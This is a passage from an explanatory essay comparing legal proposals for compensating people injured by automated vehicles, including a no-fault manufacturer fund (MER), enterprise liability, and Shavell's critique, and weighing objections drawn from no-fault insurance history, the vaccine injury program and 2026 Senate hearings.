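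The broader rule that Abraham and Rabin attribute to him would be a stronger rival to MER. If carmakers and suppliers were strictly liable for every injury, nobody would need to argue about defects, and most remaining disputes would be about how much to pay. Courts could still award full damages, but victims would need lawyers, and the rules could vary from state to state.

The cyclist's claim depends heavily on which version a court adopts. The car worked as designed, but low sun kept it from detecting her. Under Vladeck's rule as he wrote it, she has an ordinary design claim, much like Mrs. Arnold's when the car detected her too late. The cyclist must prove that a better design was feasible, and her chances are no better than they are today.

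She would be better off if the same model normally detected cyclists in that light and nobody could say why this car had failed, because she could then collect from the carmaker or any of the suppliers. She would receive $500,000 for her medical bills and lost wages, plus the value of her bicycle and whatever a jury awarded for her leg, minus her lawyer's fee. Under the broader rule, she would get this money either way.

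### Covering every new car

In a 2019 essay for the Cato Institute, University of Michigan law professor Kyle Logue proposes making automakers pay for crashes involving any new car, whether a person or a computer drives it. An injured person would claim from the car's maker and have to show only that the injury arose out of the car's use. This system would replace both negligence claims against drivers and product liability claims.

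Nobody would have to tell a Level 3 car from a Level 4 one, or wait until a quarter of vehicles were highly automated. But the law would divide cars sold before it took effect from those sold after. New cars would cost more because their price would include the cost of their accidents, while older cars might stay exempt. Logue leaves open how to handle that difference, how long a maker would remain responsible for each car, and how low-income families would afford a car.

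Logue expects automakers to pass much of the risk to car insurers by contract, so charging an automaker for a bad driver's crash may be less perverse than it sounds. Car insurers can already track braking, speed and mileage, but they have little reason to make full use of this information while health insurers, disability insurers and taxpayers bear so much of the cost of crashes. If car insurers bore more of it, they would have a stronger reason to reward careful driving. Automakers might also lease cars instead of selling them, so they could take a car back from someone who stopped paying premiums.

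Logue's plan would also favor the safer technology. If driverless cars crash less, their price would include a smaller charge for accidents than a new conventional car's would. MER would charge only the makers of highly automated vehicles, so it lacks this advantage.

Like Abraham and Rabin, Logue would let contracts set suppliers' shares of the costs, provided that the contracts don't shift costs to companies that can't pay. His compensation is less generous than MER's because he would probably limit it to economic losses. The cyclist would get $500,000 and the value of her bicycle but nothing for the permanent injury to her leg. This limit also weakens automakers' incentive to improve safety. According to estimates he mentions, the non-economic harm from crashes is more than twice the economic harm, so automakers would pay for less than a third of the total.

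Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, extends the idea to physical injuries from other AI systems, such as medical AI and robots. He would hold liable both the companies that make a system and those that deploy it. For a driverless taxi, that could include the operator.

### When two automated cars collide

All these proposals assume that a company will take enough care if it has to pay for accidents. In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), the Harvard law and economics professor Steven Shavell argues that this assumption fails when two automated cars collide. He is an unlikely critic of strict liability, having argued in 1980 that it was superior to negligence because it also influences how much of a risky activity people undertake (recounted in Wagner, *Double Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?*). Abraham and Rabin cite that earlier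 work to support MER.

Suppose Ann and Ben each own an automated car, and a collision costs each of them $25,000. Each should consider the total loss of $50,000 when deciding how safe a car to buy and how far to travel. With no liability, Ann considers only her own $25,000.

Under strict liability, Ann still bears $25,000 per collision. The maker of her car pays Ben $25,000 and recovers the money from her, ideally through a charge for each mile she travels. The maker of Ben's car reimburses Ann for her own loss.

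Shavell would have carmakers pay the damages to the state instead. Ann would then pay $25,000 through her mileage charge and also bear her own loss, for a total of $50,000. The table also includes MER, without its caps and copayments, on the assumption that each carmaker pays for injuries to its own car's occupants and passes on the cost.

| Rule | Ann's uncompensated loss | What Ann pays through her carmaker | Total |
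|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $25,000 | $0 | $25,000 |
| Strict manufacturer liability | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| MER | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Strict liability to the state | $25,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 |

In Shavell's example, Ann can spend an extra $1,000 on a safer car. Her car comes close enough to another to collide 50 times a year, and the safer car cuts the chance of a collision each time from 0.3% to 0.25%. That prevents 0.025 collisions a year and saves society $1,250, so the improvement is worth buying. But Ann saves only $625, so she doesn't buy it. She may also travel too much. If another 1,000 miles would cause 0.015 more collisions, they would cost society $750 but Ann only $375. She will make the trips if they are worth $500 to her, even though they cost society more than that.

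MER would do worse at discouraging extra driving if carmakers put its whole cost into the purchase price, as Abraham and Rabin envisage, because once Ann had bought the car, driving more would not increase her share of that cost. Selling rides instead of cars, as Smith favors, would avoid this problem.

Shavell's claim that strict manufacturer liability is no better than no liability depends on buyers knowing how safe each car is and choosing accordingly. Abraham and Rabin doubt that buyers would do this, even with insurance premiums to guide them. If buyers give little weight to safety, holding manufacturers strictly liable is better than no liability, though each company still considers only half the loss. Shavell kept the claim in the version of his paper that the *Journal of Legal Studies* published in 2020.

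In his model, a fault rule would also produce safer cars than strict liability, because manufacturers would meet the required standard to avoid paying. But people would still travel too much, and courts would have to set the right standard for driving software, which Vladeck, Abraham and Rabin all think they would do badly.

The problem is smaller if one company makes both cars, since it pays for both injuries. It doesn't arise in the cyclist's accident, because the maker of the only car involved pays for all her losses except any that MER doesn't cover. If two automated cars had hit her, MER would let her choose which car's maker to claim from, and that company couldn't recover a share from the other. Abraham and Rabin think the choices would even out over many accidents. That may be fair to the companies, but each would expect to pay only half the time, so the incentive would again be too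 weak.

Under Shavell's remedy, the payments would not compensate the victims, so the cyclist would have to rely on her own insurance. A fund could avoid this problem because carmakers' payments don't have to equal victims' compensation. After Ann and Ben's collision, it could charge each carmaker $50,000, pay Ann and Ben $25,000 each, and send the remaining $50,000 to the Treasury. Abraham and Rabin don't propose this, and carmakers would surely object to paying twice the total loss. But it would be easier to arrange through a fund than through ordinary lawsuits, where the victim receives whatever the defendant pays.

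## What are the objections to a no-fault fund, and how strong are they?

### Planning for cars that people may not own

In *Commuting to Mars* (2019), Ryan Calo calls MER "sensible and well thought out" given how Americans use cars today, but he doubts they will keep using them that way. In the 1990s, the Department of Transportation expected automated cars to follow virtual rails built into highways, and it funded a much-praised demonstration in California in 1997. Then sensors and machine learning improved, and engineers built cars that could drive on ordinary streets without guidance built into the road. A liability law written in 1997 might well have made highway operators pay for injuries.

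Calo thinks the basic technology has settled, but he expects fleets owned by manufacturers or cities to replace many private cars. Because this forecast could also be wrong, he objects to a federal scheme that would stop state legislatures and courts from experimenting. Even workers' compensation is state law and varies by state.

Abraham and Rabin reply in *The Future is Almost Here* that if Congress does nothing, product liability will govern these vehicles by default, which they consider just as sweeping an intervention as their own proposal. They partly accept the point about experiments, which is one reason for the 25% threshold. They dismiss the objection about ownership because a fleet company would have to decide whether to insure its cars against damage, just as a private owner does.

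Calo's forecast about ownership looks right so far, since Waymo owns its taxis and sells rides. But ownership matters more than Abraham and Rabin allow. Under their 2019 proposal, a car buyer could choose extra cover above the wage cap, but a taxi passenger, who buys no car, could not. The fund also excludes injuries caused by the owner's negligence. If a robotaxi company failed to install its own software update, an injured passenger might have to sue the company, and its terms of service might prevent her from doing so. Abraham and Rabin mention in a footnote that in 2016 passengers in Uber's self-driving cars in Pittsburgh had to waive the right to sue even for negligence. Congress could let the fund cover passengers injured by a robotaxi company's negligence by applying the exclusion only to private owners.

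The threshold for starting MER, 25% of registered vehicles being highly automated, is a very long way off. The United States has roughly 290 million registered vehicles, so more than 70 million would have to be highly automated. A fleet a hundred times the number of vehicles in Waymo's 2026 recall would be about 0.13% of the total. Even if every new car sold from tomorrow were highly automated, reaching 25% would take about four years at 17.5 million sales a year.

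Adoption is slower in practice. According to *Driven to Safety* (2017), a report by the American Association for Justice, the trial lawyers' organization, more than 70% of vehicles on the road in 2010 still lacked electronic stability control, which carmakers had offered since the mid-1990s.

This delay helps Abraham and Rabin answer Calo, because states can experiment in the meantime. But it helps only if Congress also waits to write the details. If Congress passed MER now, to take effect at the 25% threshold, the rules could be decades old before anyone used them.

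### Sun, snow and bad roads

In *When Cars are the Drivers* (2018), a review in the online journal Jotwell, Ellen Bublick, another law professor, praises a draft of the proposal as practical but asks how anyone will decide whether to attribute a crash to the automated vehicle or to the weather, the road or something else. Driverless cars will still meet rain and snow. They may also depend on signals from other vehicles and the road network, and thieves who strip valuable metal from a "smart" road could make the cars on it less safe.

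The cyclist's accident is this kind of case, because both the low sun and the car's sensors contributed to it. The case is easy to resolve under MER because she needs only a sufficient causal link between the car's operation and her injury, and she has one regardless of the sun's role.

The remaining part of Bublick's question is whether it is fair to charge the manufacturer for the whole injury. The charge is easy to defend when weather contributes to the injury, since an automated car can slow down in snow or not set out at all. It is harder to defend when a badly designed junction contributes, because only a public authority can rebuild it. Abraham and Rabin hint that the fund might recover money from that authority, but government immunity could defeat the claim. Experience rating would also need to adjust for location, or a company could lower its charges by avoiding snowy cities.

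Bublick suggests that carmakers might instead pay a fine for each mistake their cars record, such as running a red light, whether or not anyone is hurt. That would give engineers many more errors to learn from, but fines would not pay injured people's hospital bills, so they could only supplement a fund.

Both reviewers also wonder what is special about cars. Bublick finds MER "far from disruptive", because it applies an old argument for enterprise liability to a new product. Calo asks why a scheme justified by the complexity of algorithms should cover cars but not drones or surgical robots. Abraham and Rabin answer that American law deals with one problem at a time, citing separate funds for vaccine injuries, victims of the September 11 attacks, and birth injuries in Florida and Virginia. This is a good answer, because a scheme for cars can be worthwhile even if nobody extends it to robots.

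### What happened to earlier schemes

Critics have a stronger objection in the history of no-fault car insurance. Massachusetts introduced it in 1971. In *An Alternative Explanation for No-Fault's Demise* (2012), Nora Freeman Engstrom, a colleague of Rabin's at Stanford, describes how no-fault went from seeming inevitable to seeming dead within a decade. RAND's *The U.S. Experience with No-Fault Automobile Insurance* found that premiums and claim costs grew in no-fault states relative to the rest of the country, mainly because medical costs rose sharply. The American Association for Justice puts the eventual gap in premiums at 50%.

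Abraham and Rabin's point that drivers caused those accidents does little to explain the medical bills. In their footnotes, they quote Engstrom's finding that no-fault cost more than expected partly because it became the primary payer for medical care. MER would also be the primary payer.

Having the fund pay first moves the bill from a health insurer to a carmaker, which doesn't by itself raise the total. But hospitals may charge the fund more, or treat patients for longer, than a health insurer would allow. MER's low copayments would give a patient with $300,000 in bills little reason to care about the price. Abraham and Rabin say that charging patients more outside a network of approved providers "might also be workable". Given what happened to no-fault insurance, the fund probably needs some control of this kind.

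A no-fault fund's expected savings on transaction costs are small enough that paying more people could cancel them out. RAND's 1991 figures for transaction costs are 33% under tort and 26% under true no-fault. If those are shares of all the money spent, delivering $67 to injured people costs $100 under tort and about $90.50 under no-fault. The total bill would therefore be higher under no-fault if payments to injured people grew by more than about a tenth. Under MER they could easily grow by more than that, because it is meant to pay people who now get nothing. Paying them isn't waste, but it makes the scheme unlikely to be cheap.

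A no-fault fund may also fail to prevent delay and conflict. The evidence comes from the federal vaccine injury program, which Congress created in 1986. According to Jotwell's *Unpacking The Shortcomings Of The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2017), a 75-cent tax on each dose pays for the program, and special masters of a federal court decide the claims. In *A Dose of Reality for Specialized Courts* (2015), Engstrom examined nearly three decades of material about the program and concluded that its simplified procedures had largely failed to make decisions faster or more rational. Causation remained difficult to decide, disputes over the program's boundaries were a substantial burden, and the two sides still fought much as they would in court.

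In *Exit, Adversarialism, and the Stubborn Persistence of Tort* (2015), Engstrom finds the same tendencies in no-fault schemes more broadly. Some claims return to the tort system, and those that stay in the schemes take longer to decide and involve more lawyers and more formal procedure.

Engstrom's study of the vaccine program addressed proposals for special medical malpractice courts, not MER. Reiss (2015), in *“A Dose of Reality” Does Not Support Abolishing the VICP*, points out that the study doesn't justify abolishing the vaccine program either. Engstrom herself notes that New Zealand's no-fault scheme for car accidents is widely seen as a success. She suspects America differs because its plaintiffs' lawyers are better financed and its public services leave injured people needing more from any compensation scheme. MER would face both conditions.

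However, a no-fault fund would have one large advantage over the vaccine program, because the cause of an injury such as a cyclist's broken leg is obvious after a collision, while whether a vaccine caused an illness can be a hard scientific question. The cause of back pain after a minor crash is less obvious, and Abraham and Rabin expect minor injuries to make up most claims.

### Which claims would the fund contest?

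Abraham and Rabin acknowledge Engstrom's findings in their last footnote. They reply that MER shouldn't involve many of the discretionary decisions about eligibility that lead to such fights, but their own rules make this doubtful.

| Situation | What someone has to decide | How hard it would be |
|---|---|---|
| Owner skipped a software update | Whether the update would have prevented the crash | Very hard |
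| Owner neglected maintenance | Whether the neglected part caused the crash | Sometimes hard |
| Pedestrian stepped directly in front of the car | Whether the injury arose from the car's operation | Usually easy with video |
| Drunk driver of a conventional car hit the vehicle | Whether the automated car's part was minimal | Sometimes hard |
| Victim reports lasting pain | Whether the injury is permanent, and where it falls on the schedule | Often hard |
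| Car has several driving modes | Whether it counts as Level 4 | Hard, but perhaps only once per model |

The drunk driver matters only if Congress lets people in conventional cars claim from MER. The software update matters more, because it would bring back the inquiry that MER is supposed to end. Suppose the owner of the car that hit the cyclist had ignored an update meant to improve detection in glare. To refuse her claim, the fund would have to prove that his negligence caused her injury, which means proving that the newer software would have detected her. The fund would have to call experts, and the argument would be very close to the one about a reasonable alternative design. If the fund won, she would have to start again by suing the owner.

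Congress could avoid most of this by having the fund pay her first and then recover the money from the owner. The fund and the owner would still argue about the software, but she wouldn't have to wait for the result. Disputes over lasting pain are harder to remedy. Workers' compensation has to settle them too, and a schedule that pays up to $500,000 would give both sides good reason to hire doctors.

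### What injured people would give up

The American Association for Justice's report predates MER, but its objections to no-fault also apply to MER. The association argues that limits on payment shortchange the seriously injured, and that compensation schemes which replace lawsuits take away constitutional rights. Its members earn their living from lawsuits, which is a reason to check the argument but not to ignore it.

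The caps would cost some people a lot of money. In the Benavides case, $43 million of the verdict against Tesla was compensatory damages. If the car had been Level 4 and MER had been in force, the dead woman's heirs could have received at most $1 million from the fund, though they could still have sued for punitive damages. Abraham and Rabin say their limits are "not set in stone" and are meant to leave the vast majority of victims fully compensated.

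The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, concedes that cases about machine learning are likely to be so complex that people without traumatic injuries would rarely be able to bring them. It therefore suggests that strict liability may one day be necessary, but defines this loosely, sometimes as responsibility for every crash a car causes and sometimes as a rule against unreasonably dangerous products. Under the first definition, people would qualify for payment in much the same circumstances as under Abraham and Rabin's proposal, but they would go through the courts and could recover full damages. People with grave injuries and a strong case would lose most if the fund were chosen instead, while those with moderate injuries or no provable defect would gain.

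The constitutional argument for MER rests on this exchange. In the 1917 case that Abraham and Rabin cite, the Supreme Court allowed a reduction in what injured workers could recover because they received moderate compensation in every case and a certain, speedy remedy in return. Abraham and Rabin also cite a 1990 Kansas decision requiring a viable substitute for a lost right to sue, but note that the Supreme Court has never clearly adopted that test.

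The 1917 case supports a federal fund only indirectly, because it concerned a state law and the Seventh Amendment's guarantee of a jury binds only the federal government. The fairness of the exchange also depends on how well the scheme works. Engstrom argues about malpractice courts that a promise of faster and more reliable decisions justifies taking away the right to sue only if the promise is realistic. MER is easier to justify than those courts because it would also pay people who have no claim today, but that justification would be weaker if the fund took years to decide claims.

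Another objection is that replacing trials with a fund would lose the information that trials reveal. The American Association for Justice gives the example of David Larsen, who was injured in 1964 when a collision drove his Chevrolet Corvair's steering mechanism into his head. General Motors argued that it had no duty to design a car that protected people in a crash. The court disagreed, and carmakers have had to consider crash safety ever since. Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Vehicles* likewise argues that public trials expose the causes of crashes and force manufacturers to change their products. A fund that paid claims without investigating why cars crashed could not do this.

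Toyota's sudden acceleration troubles show how hard it is to know whether a trial has uncovered a defect that investigators missed or the jury has believed something untrue. Calo recounts that the Department of Transportation lacked the expertise to examine Toyota's software and turned to NASA, which cleared the software after four months. But experts told an Oklahoma jury that the source code contained bugs that could cause sudden acceleration, and the jury found against Toyota.

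Abraham and Rabin would keep punitive damages suits, and they also suggest telling buyers how much each model has cost the fund, alongside its fuel economy. Buyers could tell from a high figure that a model was dangerous, but not why. Someone else, most obviously NHTSA, would have to investigate. But Cantwell (2026), in *Sen. Cantwell Opening Statement*, told the Senate Commerce Committee that NHTSA had lost a quarter of its employees and that its automation office had at one point shrunk to four people. NHTSA also opened 41% fewer recall investigations in 2025 than the year before. The loss of disclosure is therefore a serious objection, though Congress could meet part of it by making manufacturers publish the crash data behind every claim the fund pays.

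### Incentives and the price of the car

MER's early market-share charges would not reward a safer manufacturer, and the vaccine program has the same weakness because its tax is the same for every dose. The American Association for Justice points to a 2011 case in which the Supreme Court barred claims over the design of a vaccine that its maker had not updated in more than half a century. Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that nobody would now make sure manufacturers kept up with science.

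MER can avoid this more easily than Abraham and Rabin suppose, because the fund should already have plenty of data by the time the 25% threshold is reached. A quarter of American driving is nearly 800 billion miles a year. A manufacturer with 1% of that would cover almost 8 billion miles a year, about 40 times the total distance Waymo has driven without a human at the wheel. Since Waymo's record already allows useful estimates of injury rates, the fund could base charges on each company's own record from the start, except for the smallest companies.

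The effect on prices is a stronger objection. MER would add the cost of accidents to the price of an automated car, while the buyer of a conventional car would pay for insurance later, in installments. This could discourage people from buying the safer vehicle even if it cost less over its lifetime. Letting people in conventional cars claim from the fund would raise the price further, because it would then cover some crashes caused by careless human drivers. Bublick reports that Abraham and Rabin's draft suggested government subsidies to offset the higher costs. Fleet companies would be less affected, since they can spread the charge over every ride.

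### Would Congress bar these lawsuits?

At the Senate hearing on February 4, 2026, members of both parties objected to companies keeping injured passengers out of court. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, pressed Waymo's Mauricio Peña about the binding arbitration clause in the company's terms of service and said she would not allow the practice to spread from apps to cars. Peña said the subject was outside his expertise. Smith told her such terms were "unfortunately" common and that people rarely notice them until they are hurt.

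According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Commerce Holds Long-Awaited AV Hearing*, Republican Bernie Moreno raised the same concern. Peña and Tesla's Lars Moravy answered that their companies would take legal responsibility for anything a hardware or software failure caused. That promise would not clearly help the cyclist, because the car involved worked as designed. Consumer Watchdog had already complained that similar earlier pledges were unwritten and seemed to apply only after someone decided that the technology was at fault.

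Unlike an arbitration clause, MER offers injured people something in return for the right to sue. Senators who want more liability would still be hard to win over, because MER's most visible feature is a ban on suing carmakers. The industry wasn't asking for a fund either. The Eno Center reports that the industry's trade association wanted Congress to require each company to make a documented safety case, set up a national data repository and update vehicle standards, all alongside state law. A bill limited to those measures would leave liability unchanged. The risk is vague wording about which state laws the bill overrides. Cantwell quoted Smith's testimony that he had read many versions of such wording and found the effect unclear every time.

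Rabin himself seemed to see no urgency when he spoke to Stanford Law School in 2023. He expected conventional vehicles to remain prominent for many years, and he predicted that a fairly small number of serious accidents would make regulators or the companies pull back quickly. Cruise did pull back after its taxi dragged a pedestrian later that year, but Waymo kept expanding.
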